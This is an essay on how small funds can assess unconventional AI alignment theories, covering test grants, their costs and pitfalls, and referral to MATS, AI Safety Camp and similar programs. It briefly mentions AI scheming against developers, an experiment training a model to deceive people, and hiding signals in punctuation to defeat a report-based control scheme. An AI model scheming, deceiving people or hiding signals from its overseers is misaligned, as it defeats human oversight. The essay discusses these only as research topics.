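Scott Alexander's ACX Grants program has published more about what happened after its grants were made. His *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* collects three-year reports from the first cohort and one-year reports from the second. The two rounds cost about $3 million. The first funded about forty projects, so if the second funded a similar number, the average grant was a little under $40,000. These were ordinary project grants, but many were small bets on unusual ideas, and the follow-up shows how hard it is to find out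 whether such bets succeeded.

Some results were easy to count. One grant paid for a typist for Saharon Shelah, a prolific mathematician many of whose discoveries were still handwritten, and more than fifty new papers and preprints have since become available. Alexander found most other projects much harder to value because they had produced only an intermediate result or something vague, such as a white paper that might guide later decisions.

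Many grantees hadn't replied to Alexander's request for an update, and several said it had gone to their spam folders. One who hadn't replied had received a grant to get started in AI safety research, and Alexander found that he now runs the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires. Another, who was looking for the molecular targets of antibiotics, had rated his progress 8 out of 10 after one year, where 5 meant about as well as expected, but sent nothing after three years.

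People seem to answer more reliably when money depends on it. According to *ACX Grants Results 2025*, 40 of the 42 new grantees had replied to an email asking whether they still wanted their grants. A fund could hold back a few hundred dollars of a test grant until the applicant reports, then pay it regardless of the result.

### Two weeks of engineering instead of cash

AE Studio, a software company, runs a scheme for alignment ideas that would otherwise go untested. DARPA, the US military's research agency, pays for it. Applicants had until 27 March 2026 to submit a 500-word abstract, which AE Studio expected to take less than ten minutes. The company planned to choose six researchers and give each a two-week pilot with a team of engineers.

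The researcher brings the idea, spends about two hours a week with the team and receives $1,000. The engineers do more than 60 hours of work and produce a final report. AE Studio then recommends promising pilots to DARPA for a three-month extension.

This could be worth more to the engineer than $2,000 in cash, because he knows which experiment he wants but may not know how to train a language model to write reports from a list of fifty sentences. It would also help the funder tell a bad idea from bad programming, because every applicant gets the same professional team.

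AE Studio was looking for ideas with high potential upside. When a reader asked for a more concrete definition, it hesitated to give one because it wanted many kinds of ideas. That is sensible for choosing pilots, since a narrow definition would exclude the strangest proposals. But it leaves researchers unsure what results would earn the extension, and someone who sees the results before setting a threshold can easily find a reason to call them promising. Each researcher and AE Studio could still agree on a threshold before the two-week pilot begins.

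Grant programs also lose applicants who object to the source of the money, however good their ideas are. One reader, for example, objected that military funding had no place in AI safety.

### Staged grants in science

The Gates Foundation started a two-stage grant scheme, Grand Challenges Explorations, in 2008. Applicants wrote two pages about a bold idea in global health and didn't need preliminary data. Winners received $100,000, and those whose projects went well could apply for up to $1 million more. The first round drew nearly 4,000 proposals and led to 104 grants. Reviewers therefore rejected 97% of the proposals based on the two pages alone, so a fund that copies the scheme still needs a cheap way to choose which ideas to test.

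From 1990, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) let its program officers award small exploratory grants without outside review. In 2009 it replaced them with a similar grant of up to $300,000 over two years. Wagner and Alexander (2013) evaluated the earlier program using citations, interviews and a survey, and judged it highly successful at supporting research that changed its field. Yet program officers had spent far less on these grants than the 5% of their budgets that NSF allowed. If NSF's staff were reluctant to make grants that seemed to work, staff at a small fund may be too.

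Both schemes apply to alignment theory only by analogy. Their first grants were also much larger than a tiny test grant, so a scientist could run a proper experiment before anyone judged the result.

### A $30,000 grant for an unfamiliar theory

A small funder can back theory it can't easily check. In April 2019, for example, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended a $30,000 grant for David Girardo to work on "a research agenda rigorously connecting the internal and external views of value synthesis".

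Alex Zhu, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, called the work "deconfusion" research, which tries to clarify basic concepts so that people can state problems precisely. Girardo wanted to find the basic elements needed to represent abstractions that build on one another in levels. He drew on type theory, category theory, differential geometry and theoretical neuroscience. Few readers know all four fields, so hardly anyone could have judged the agenda from the description.

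Zhu said he supported the grant because he thought Girardo's research directions were very promising, he learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked, and a MIRI researcher, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, had also recommended funding. Zhu added that researchers at MIRI would assess the quality of the work. He described his own impressions in almost the same words when supporting two other theory grants of $30,000 in that round.

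The fund's managers first scored each application from −5 to +5, but some felt that this favoured grants everyone found vaguely good and nobody was excited about. They then let each manager direct 15% of the budget mostly at their own discretion, unless another manager vetoed the choice. The two methods produced nearly the same list of grants, and the announcement doesn't indicate how much support Girardo's grant had from the other managers.

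The announcement drew more than 180 comments, some harsh, but criticism of Girardo's grant was only indirect. One commenter counted four grants that several people still had concerns about, none of them Zhu's. Another, who doubted a different grant, cited many of Zhu's as examples of backing promising people who were trying something new.

The broader complaints do apply to it. One reader worried that grants seemed to depend on a single person's opinion, and others disliked how much it helped to know a fund manager. Oliver Habryka, then also a manager, replied that applicants didn't have to know a manager, but that referrals from people the managers trusted mattered a lot. He estimated that vetting a stranger properly took at least 5 and often 10 extra hours. Girardo had talked with Zhu and had a recommendation from MIRI, while the engineer, whose theory is equally unfamiliar, has neither.

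Little is publicly known about what happened next. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) payout page lists 21 grantees and $875,150, while the announcement listed 23 grantees and $923,150. The only two recommended grants that add up to the missing $48,000 were for $28,000 and $20,000, so LTFF very probably paid Girardo his $30,000.

Two years later, Sempere searched for public evidence of what grantees from that round and the previous one had achieved (*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, 2021). He judged that 11 of 23 projects had gone at least as well as expected and 6 had gone worse. He found very little information about the other 6, which had received 36% of the money. He published only two of his individual evaluations, and neither was about Girardo. MIRI's assessment of Girardo's work doesn't appear to be public either.

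None of this is evidence that the research failed. Sempere was at first inclined to assume grantees with no visible results had produced nothing. When he followed up with some of them, he found that a few had done work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to interpret. MIRI also kept its own research private by default at the time, so it could have valued Girardo's ideas without saying so.

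The published reasoning covers the amount of money and who would assess the work, but not a question, a date or a rule for further funding, though Zhu and Girardo may have agreed on those privately. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) round was more specific. It included $35,000 for John Wentworth to develop ways of testing the empirical claim that very different minds, learning about the same world, tend to arrive at similar abstractions, so an outsider can at least ask whether he tested it.

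Sempere also found that people who had already done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do significantly better. He saw a pattern in which people first work for free, show that they can do it, and are paid later. A test grant could pay for that initial work.

### The cost of sending a small sum

A $2,000 grant costs the fund a lot more than $2,000. In the discussion of the 2019 round, Habryka roughly estimated that processing a grant cost about $2,000 on average, and that each additional grant added perhaps $1,000 to $2,000. If an expert also spends ten hours, at $100 an hour, agreeing on the question and reading the answer, the total comes to the $5,000 assumed in the example.

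The Long-Term Future Fund had a minimum grant of $10,000 at the time, and rejected some applicants partly because they had asked for less. One reader pointed out that this encouraged people to ask for more than they needed. Another argued that a $5,000 grant could be worth $50,000, so the managers should subtract the processing cost when judging a small request.

The Long-Term Future Fund has considered small grants. It published a fictionalised list of nine grants close to its funding threshold, ranging from $6,000 to $175,000, with a median of $50,000. The $6,000 grant was for weekend work by someone with a full-time job. But a reader asked whether the fund often paid for a minimal version of a project instead of the whole budget, which suggests that applicants didn't know this was an option.

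Funds can share the fixed cost. ACX Grants, for instance, has used Manifund to handle its payments and administration. Several small funds could do the same and send out their test grants in one monthly batch.

Vetting time is harder to cut. Habryka expected the average grant to do more harm than good if the managers relied only on the application instead of spending an extra 5 to 10 hours on vetting. If a test grant needs all of that first, it takes about as much time as a full review and is no longer a quick filter. The fund can reasonably vet less when the sum is small and the project is harmless. A month of simulating pumps could do little harm, but an experiment that trains a model to deceive people needs a proper check, even if it costs only $500.

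### When a month is too short

A theorist may spend a month finding out that a definition is wrong. That can be progress, but the fund may not recognise it. If this happened so often that only 20% of worthwhile theories passed the test, the fund in the example would lose about $1,200 on each application it tested.

The fund could give theorists more time. If a longer test costs $20,000 and brings the pass rate for worthwhile theories back to 60%, the fund gains about $6,800 on each application. The longer test is then better than a tiny one, although both are worse than a $5,000 test that works. LTFF's six-month stipends were close to this longer test, but most had no question agreed in advance.

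The fund can use a tiny grant to test a step that the theory needs, rather than to seek evidence that the theory is true. The engineer can find out within a month whether fifty sentences are enough for a pumping station. A month is too short to establish whether closed systems are the right approach to alignment, and if the fund asks him that, it will probably get an essay instead of a test result.

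Some theories have no step that anyone can test quickly enough for a tiny grant. For these, the fund should skip the test grant and either review the application in full or reject it, because an artificial milestone would only add noise to the decision.

### Working to the test

An applicant who needs the larger grant has a strong reason to produce whatever the decision rule rewards. Habryka was wary of conditional grants to organisations because he thought they encouraged recipients to do the minimum needed to meet the conditions and made them less open with the funder. He preferred to give money unconditionally and explain what would lead to another grant.

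A test grant to an individual can work similarly, because the applicant keeps the money whatever happens and only the next grant depends on the result. But the engineer could still be tempted to tune his fifty sentences to the faults he expects, or to run the simulation twenty times and report the best run. If applicants with weak projects learned to pass this way, the test would soon be useless. In the example, the fund loses money once more than 38% of weak projects pass.

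Keeping the ten faults secret until the end prevents much of this. The fund can also run the final comparison itself, and ask for the code and notes instead of a polished report. It should choose a question whose answer would be interesting either way, so that an honest negative result is worth publishing. If the engineer finds that fifty sentences are too few but two hundred are enough, he has failed the test as written but learned something useful, and the fund should let him apply again with a new question.

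### A small grant as a public endorsement

People may treat even a small grant as a sign that experts approve of the theory. The engineer could put the fund's name on his website, and the next funder might take it as a recommendation.

In 2019, LTFF gave $30,000 to Alex Turner for work on how to limit an AI's unintended effects on the world. Habryka admired the way Turner studied, published early and sought feedback, but doubted that his line of research would solve the central problems. He warned readers not to take the grant as an endorsement of the research direction. He said he probably wouldn't have recommended the grant, or would have recommended less money, if other researchers he trusted hadn't been excited about the work.

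In the same round, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $50,000 to Ought, a nonprofit short of staff rather than money, partly to show what kind of organisation the fund was likely to support. Because funders sometimes use a modest grant as a deliberate signal, outsiders can hardly tell which grants to ignore.

The fund can reduce the confusion by publishing the question each grant is meant to answer. "We paid $2,000 to find out whether fifty sentences can control a simulated pumping station" is much harder to mistake for praise than "we support research on closure theory". With the applicant's permission, the fund could also publish the answer, which would help a later funder more than knowing who paid for the test.

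### The decision that never comes

A test grant is useful to the fund only if someone acts on the result. In 2019, Habryka said the fund managers wanted to follow up on their grants but didn't have the time. For now, he expected to evaluate past work when the same people applied again. This saves effort and means each evaluation informs a new funding decision, but it misses anyone who doesn't reapply, including people who did well and found money elsewhere.

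To include this risk in the formula, let *d* be the chance that the fund makes the decision it promised. The fund pays for the test either way, so its expected gain in the example is −$5,000 + *d* × $26,800. It needs to keep its promise at least 19% of the time to break even, and if *d* is 50%, the gain falls from about $22,000 to $8,400. The applicant also loses a month and may have turned down other work while waiting.

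The most common reason for breaking the promise may be a lack of money. For every 100 projects it tests, the fund in the example has to make about 11.5 larger grants, which cost $920,000. It should therefore reserve $9,200 for follow-on grants whenever it starts a $5,000 test. With a budget of $1 million, it could test about 70 projects and would expect to give follow-on grants to one worthwhile project and seven weak ones. If it spent the whole million on tests, it would have no money left to support the projects it selected.

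In its spring 2021 round, LTFF set aside $26,500 for possible later spending, so reserving money is at least practical for a small fund. A fund that can't reserve money, or might close before the test ends, should tell the applicant at the start. It could instead ask another funder to agree to the question and decision rule beforehand, so that a funder with money is ready to consider the result.

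## Referral to MATS, AI Safety Camp and similar programs

If the fund can't judge the engineer's theory and can't afford to test it, it can refer him to a program that trains new alignment researchers, where other people would watch him work for about three months. The fund would spend half an hour on an introduction, without giving a verdict on closure, and ask afterwards how he did.

Referral only works if the program accepts the applicant. MATS had about 120 places and 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, so the average applicant's chance was roughly one in twenty. MATS rejects the rest before they work with a mentor, based on an application and perhaps a test or an interview. Its first form takes only an hour or two, so it has usually seen less of the theory than the fund has.

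### Introductions and polite rejections

"You might consider applying to MATS" is often a kind way to say no. Suppose the fund says this to all 43 applicants who passed the first filter in the invented round, 4 of whom have worthwhile theories, and that MATS accepts 15% of the worthwhile applicants and 5% of the weak ones. On average, 0.6 worthwhile applicants and about 2 weak ones get a place. If the fund then forgets about everyone else, it loses 85% of the worthwhile theories. MATS was looking for people who would do well with its mentors, while the fund was looking for worthwhile theories, so MATS hasn't made a mistake by rejecting these applicants.

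A referral only filters applications if the fund uses the result. Before referring an applicant, the fund should decide when it will look at the application again and what it will do if the program rejects them. If it has already decided to reject the applicant, it should tell them so and mention the program separately.

A useful introduction goes to a named person who has agreed to read it. It describes what the fund saw the applicant do and what the fund couldn't judge, which is much more useful to a mentor than a phrase like "a promising independent researcher". If the engineer had done the two-week trial described earlier, the fund could write that he found a way to hide signals in punctuation, repaired his theorem, and explained what the new version no longer guaranteed. It could add that nobody at the fund knows whether a system restricted in this way would be useful.

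The fund also has to be selective. Only 9% of the 43 applicants are worthwhile, so if it recommends them all, mentors will soon stop reading its emails. Recommending only the 11 who would pass two independent filters raises the worthwhile share to 29%.

MATS has some evidence on whether references help. It let each applicant name two referees, and its *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of the rest. For applicants with a referee from an industry unrelated to AI, the rate was only 4.4%. The engineer's former boss would be this kind of referee.

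Applicants who know someone at an AI safety organisation have often worked in the field already, so the reference may have had little effect of its own. Among Empirical applicants in the final stage, having such a referee predicted ranking with an AUC of just 0.57. It predicted later work even less well. In an earlier cohort of 86 fellows, mentors rated those with an AI safety referee about a third of a point higher out of ten, according to MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* But once the analysis accounted for reviewers' scores, the type of referee added nothing to the prediction. A fund's name on an introduction is therefore probably less useful than a specific account of what the applicant did. MATS sends referees its own questions instead of asking for a letter, so a fund that agrees to be a referee can give that account in its answers.

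Rejected applicants can apply again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants. People who came close the first time are more likely to come back, and many have gained experience in between, so the difference doesn't mean that anyone's chance more than doubles on the second attempt.

A referral can also amount to a rejection if it comes after a program's deadline. Applications for the MATS program that starts in January 2027 closed on 6 September 2026, so anyone the fund refers in October has to wait for a later round.

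### How MATS treats someone with his own theory

MATS matches fellows to mentors who already have a research agenda. The mentors differ in how much freedom they give, as MATS explains in its stream descriptions for autumn 2026:

- In a stream on scheming, where an AI system secretly works against its developers, the mentors set the overall direction.
- In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the project and fellows decide how to carry it out.
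- In the Anthropic stream, mentors pitch projects and fellows can pitch their own. Fellows then have about a week to try some out before they state their preferences.
- One biosecurity mentor welcomes ideas he hasn't thought of, as long as he agrees that they are useful and feasible.

MATS's Theory track looks like the natural fit for the engineer. Its streams work on agent foundations, formal models of trust and agency, the theory of interpretability, and AI welfare. MATS presents the track as a bet that experiments on today's models won't settle some of the hardest questions. It gives less weight to an applicant's background than to a demonstrated ability to do hard formal work, ideally in writing that mentors can read. The engineer's forty pages only sketch his proofs, so he would do better to send the three pages from a successful trial.

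Even in this track, he would mostly work on a mentor's questions. At the Alignment Research Center, which ran the ELK contest, the mentor and fellow choose a project together, based on the center's research goals and the fellow's preferences. The center is trying to explain mathematically how neural networks produce their behaviour. A fellow there meets a mentor for at least an hour a week and spends about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their work. Abram Demski's stream allows some flexibility in choosing a project.

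Whether a theory like closure is considered therefore depends largely on the mentors, whom MATS chooses before any fellow applies. For its winter 2024–25 program, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, while MATS expected to take 80. MATS describes the selection as a "chain of trust", in which advisors select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select projects. Twelve advisors rated the prospective mentors, and at least three advisors looked at each application but one.

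MATS generally accepted mentors with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10. It also accepted some rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly because it suspected that its advisors shared certain biases. It paid special attention to advisors who specialised in neglected areas. This helps mentors with unusual interests, but if no MATS mentor studies anything like closure, the engineer still has no obvious stream to apply to, however good his mathematics is.

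A fund that relies on MATS also relies on the advisors MATS consults. One reader objected that summary statistics about the advisors didn't let outsiders check whether this reliance was justified, and MATS later named some of them.

If the engineer gets in and does well, the fund will learn that he can do research under supervision, which is useful if it was unsure about him. But he may have spent the three months on his mentor's theory, in which case nobody has checked his own. MATS says fellows who thrive are willing to revise or abandon their initial ideas. If he abandons closure, the fund should ask him why, because he may have found a flaw in it or may just have joined a mentor with a different project.

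### What the extension decision tells a fund

At the end of the program, fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months with funding. MATS bases its decision on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's milestones, which in past programs were a research plan and a symposium poster. According to MATS (2026), about 75% of fellows continue. Since MATS accepts about 80% of those who apply, this implies that nearly all fellows apply.

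A filter that passes three-quarters of people can't reveal much about the ones who pass. Suppose that half the fellows are strong, and that 90% of the strong ones and 60% of the others continue. A fellow who continues has a 60% chance of being strong, up from 50%, while one who doesn't continue has only a 20% chance. So the fund learns more when someone doesn't get an extension, provided it checks whether they were rejected or left for a job.

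Mentors rarely express serious doubts. In a 2023 evaluation by MATS, mentors of 94% of fellows rated their enthusiasm for the fellow continuing at 7 out of 10 or higher. In four later cohorts, the average mentor rating was between 7.2 and 7.5, so if a mentor tells a fund "seven out of ten", that rating is slightly below average.

Reviewers' scores for the research plans seem to measure something different from mentors' ratings, or very little at all. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared the two in three cohorts and found correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. The plan scores' correlations with later publications were between −0.04 and 0.08. Combining plan scores with mentors' ratings would improve the decision if both contained real information about different qualities, but would make it worse if the plan scores are mostly noise. We can't tell from these figures which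 is the case. Publications are also a poor measure for theorists, whose work usually takes longer to appear.

For a fund, the mentor's detailed opinion is probably the most useful thing to come out of MATS. In an alumni survey, 21 people credited a reference from their mentor with helping them, according to MATS's *Where do MATS alumni go?* The survey had 123 respondents, who chose to take part and were probably more successful than average. After 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, MATS recommended standardised mentor evaluations. A fund can make a start by asking every mentor the same three questions:

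- Which important idea in the project came from the fellow?
- What did the fellow do when something failed?
- Would you supervise this person again on a project of their own choosing?

### How well applications predicted mentors' ratings

The case for referral assumes that watching people work reveals things their applications don't. MATS can test part of this because it has application data and mentors' ratings for the same fellows. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tried to predict the ratings from education, coding scores and counts of each fellow's skills. For the later two cohorts, it added human reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence and publication record. The result is an R², the share of variation in ratings that the application data explain.

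| Cohort | Fellows | R² | R² corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 0.08 | about 0 |
| 8.0 | 67 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 9.0 | 55 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

The accompanying summary puts the share below 25% in every cohort, but the R² column contradicts this for two of the three. The summary may still be close to the truth, because with so few fellows, a model with many predictors will match some of the random variation by luck. The standard correction is 1 − (1 − R²)(*n* − 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1), where *n* is the number of fellows and *k* the number of predictors. MATS didn't report it. The last column applies it, assuming five predictors in the first cohort and nine in the other two, as the description of the data suggests.

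Range restriction and noise in the ratings probably lower these numbers. Still, mentors who had watched fellows for three months often rated them higher or lower than expected from their applications. That supports letting applicants work under observation when their promise is uncertain. It also means the written stages, which reject most of MATS's applicants, probably reject some people whom mentors would have rated highly.

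### AI Safety Camp's route for outsiders

AI Safety Camp, which runs for three months each year, is a better fit for someone who wants to work on their own idea. Its 2026 call welcomed "deconfusion research", the kind of conceptual work LTFF funded with its grant to David Girardo.

The engineer might not qualify as a research lead. AI Safety Camp requires leads to have some research experience, such as a year of a PhD, a research internship at an AI safety organisation, or an earlier program like MATS. It says other experience can count, so he should ask whether his does. If it doesn't, he could join somebody else's team, but then nobody would be working on closure.

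For the 2026 edition, the process took about three months:

1. Leads sent in a proposal by 28 September 2025. The organiser whose ideas were closest to the project helped the lead improve it, with comments from former leads and other trusted people. Everyone who applied on time got at least one call.
2. Leads submitted a refined version by 19 October, and the organisers judged only that version.
3. The camp published the accepted projects, and people applied to join them.
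4. Leads chose their teams by 21 December and started work in January.

The organisers considered whether the plan suited a remote team with three months, whether the project could do harm, and whether the lead had the skills and time to finish it. They also asked for a theory of change, meaning an explanation of how success would make the world safer. One organiser of earlier editions accepted any project that had a reasonable plan, limited risks, and a theory of change that made sense under some consistent set of assumptions. The engineer could pass this test by explaining how operators would use a system whose reports always determine its actions, without having to prove that anyone can build one.

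Judging the refined proposal is a good idea that a fund could copy. It gives outsiders a chance to fix problems that come from not knowing the field's vocabulary. The organisers can also see whether a lead responds to criticism or ignores it, which they couldn't learn from the first draft.

AI Safety Camp accepts strange proposals. Its 2026 list includes a project on why AI systems might struggle to hold themselves together as they become more capable. The project's lead warned that the proposal had an unusual style, and told readers that finding it engaging was a good sign that they should apply. The goal of another project was to create a language in which people and AI systems could negotiate their values, partly through emoji or similar symbols.

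### Recruiting a team as a second filter

An accepted project lead still has to persuade strangers to join the team. AI Safety Camp had no money for stipends in 2026 when it invited proposals, so team members had to be willing to work unpaid. In the ninth edition, 130 participants joined 26 projects, an average of five per project.

Recruiting a team tests whether the lead can explain the idea and whether it sounds worth several months of someone's time, but not whether it is right. Many participants are new to AI safety, so they may be less able than the fund to spot a circular proof. A confident lead with an empty theory could recruit a team more easily than a careful one who lists everything that might go wrong.

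The work that follows is more informative. If the engineer has to teach closure to four people, they will keep asking what it means, and one of them may find the punctuation trick in the first week. But this is a time-consuming way to find a flaw. Five people working ten hours a week for 14 weeks spend 700 hours. A thirty-hour review would take far less time overall, though the fund would have to provide it. Before referring someone with a long manuscript, the fund should at least send him one known objection, so that a team doesn't spend three months on a mistake he could have found in an afternoon.

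The fund may also have to do its own assessment at the end. The camp's early organisers considered evaluating participants so they could recommend some to senior researchers, but decided against it because they thought people would feel watched and start competing. The fund can instead go to the final presentations, read what the team wrote, and ask two team members what has changed in the theory since January.

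### What became of the camp's participants

AI Safety Camp lists the positions it knows its alumni later took, including founder roles at ten organisations (Apollo Research is one), at least 29 jobs, and internships and other posts. These numbers cover seven years and don't show how many of those people would have entered the field anyway. The organisers consider jobs at OpenAI harmful on balance.

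They also list about $1.4 million in later grants to 11 projects that began at the camp, but two received around 65% of the money. One of these, which received $305,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, argued that advanced AI is inherently unsafe. A critic of the camp who didn't understand related writing on this argument thought it more than 90% likely to be crankery. An organiser replied that insiders shouldn't spread quick, confident verdicts on work they hadn't studied, and asked what would follow if there were even a 5% chance that the argument was sound. A fund that had referred this project's lead to the camp would have learned that another funder was interested, but would still have had to decide whether the argument was any good.

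The best outside evidence comes from Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions. Of these, 21 first published on AI after the camp, not counting their camp project. Arb then excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left 8 people (7.9% of the sample) whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 15%. Arb's own estimate was 5–10%, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher.

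Arb also surveyed participants from all editions. About a tenth of them (24 people) answered, and 4 said the camp was pivotal in their move to alignment research. If it wasn't pivotal for anyone who didn't answer, the rate among all participants would be 1.6%.

The assessment wasn't fully independent. The camp's organisers commissioned it, and Holton and Yagudin, who wrote it, disclosed that both of Arb's directors had attended the camp. Holton investigated separately, but the directors and the organisers could comment before publication. Arb also didn't try to judge the quality of anyone's research, because it considered that too difficult.

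The camp has also changed, which is a bigger problem for a fund that wants to refer the engineer. Arb tracked people from editions that ran before the camp adopted its current system, in which leads recruit teams for their own proposals. A manager who assessed the camp for LTFF made the same point and recommended against funding it. He thought the new leads were markedly worse than those of earlier years, and he was excited about only a small fraction of the projects. He didn't think the camp's past record was a good enough reason to ignore what he saw in the new proposals.

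### The argument about openness

Other critics have said that the camp's scope is too broad and that the best applicants now go to more prestigious programs such as MATS. One suggested letting donors fund only certain kinds of project, so that someone who wanted technical research wouldn't also pay for advocacy. The organisers replied that they spend more than half their time on communication and logistics that all the projects share. They had also avoided separate fundraising because it could cause conflict within the camp.

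The organiser who described the acceptance test also defended the camp's openness. She argued that the solution to alignment may be something nobody has thought of yet, and that people can only find it by following their own ideas without central control. In her view, the camp's lower bar lets in people whom MATS doesn't yet recognise, some of whom get into MATS later. She also thought that participants, as adults, could read a project plan and decide for themselves.

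This is a good reason for a small fund that cares about unconventional theory to welcome a program like the camp, which is also cheap. The organisers estimated they could run 25 projects in 2026 on about $61,000, or $2,440 per project, about half the size of a single test grant in the earlier example. But the same openness means that a fund shouldn't treat acceptance as evidence that a theory is sound.

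AI Safety Camp may become more selective. In its fundraising appeal for the next edition, it said it intends to evaluate research assumptions more rigorously during the application process. The fund would learn more from an acceptance if this means asking leads which assumption their theory depends on and how the team could test it. But if organisers reject assumptions because they disagree with them, unconventional applicants would lose one of the few programs that might take them.

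### Programs closer to unconventional theory

Three smaller organisations may suit the engineer better than a general program. Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, brings researchers from fields such as biology, physics and the social sciences into AI safety. Iliad organises conferences and other events on the mathematics of alignment. Dovetail is a small research group that works on agent foundations and has trained fellows.

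A control engineer who wants to connect his discipline to alignment is a natural applicant to Principles of Intelligence. If he needs someone to check a theorem about idealised agents, Dovetail is closer to the subject. An Iliad conference could be the easiest place to start, because he would need only a talk or a few conversations rather than a three-month place. One unconventional project at AI Safety Camp was about AI systems that might move to designs people can't interpret, and its lead had already presented his work at an Iliad event.

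Small programs have few places, so a bare suggestion to apply may be no more useful than it is with MATS. Before it refers anyone, the fund should ask each organisation:

- how many people applied to the last round and how many got in
- whether fellows can work on a theory they bring with them
- who reads that theory before the decision
- what earlier outsiders produced, including those whose projects failed
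- whether the program would give reasons for a rejection, if the applicant agrees

The last question matters most for the engineer. If a mathematician at one of these programs turns him down because his second theorem assumes its conclusion, the fund has its answer, but it learns nothing about closure if he was turned down because the program was full.

### Following up on referrals

No funder appears to have published what happened to the people it referred to other programs. Without such a record, a fund can't tell whether its referrals help anyone or whether applicants take them as rejections and give up.

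Keeping a record of referrals would take a few minutes per person. The fund would note where it sent them, what it said about them, whether they applied, whether they got in and, if not, why. A year later it would look at what they had produced. The record should include people who never applied, since they may have taken the referral as a rejection.

A single small fund won't learn much from its own referral results. If it referred 43 people a year and one in twenty got a place, only about two people would get in. To find out whether introductions work, funds could take applicants they are willing to recommend, personally introduce a randomly chosen half to the program, and only tell the others about it. If introductions raised the chance of a place from 5% to 15%, the funds would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Several funds would have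 to share their records for years to reach that number. They should tell applicants about the experiment.

In the meantime, a fund can learn from individual cases. Every few months, it could call two people it referred who weren't accepted and ask what reason they were given and what they did next. If one of them has since repaired their theory, the fund can review it without waiting for another program to accept them.
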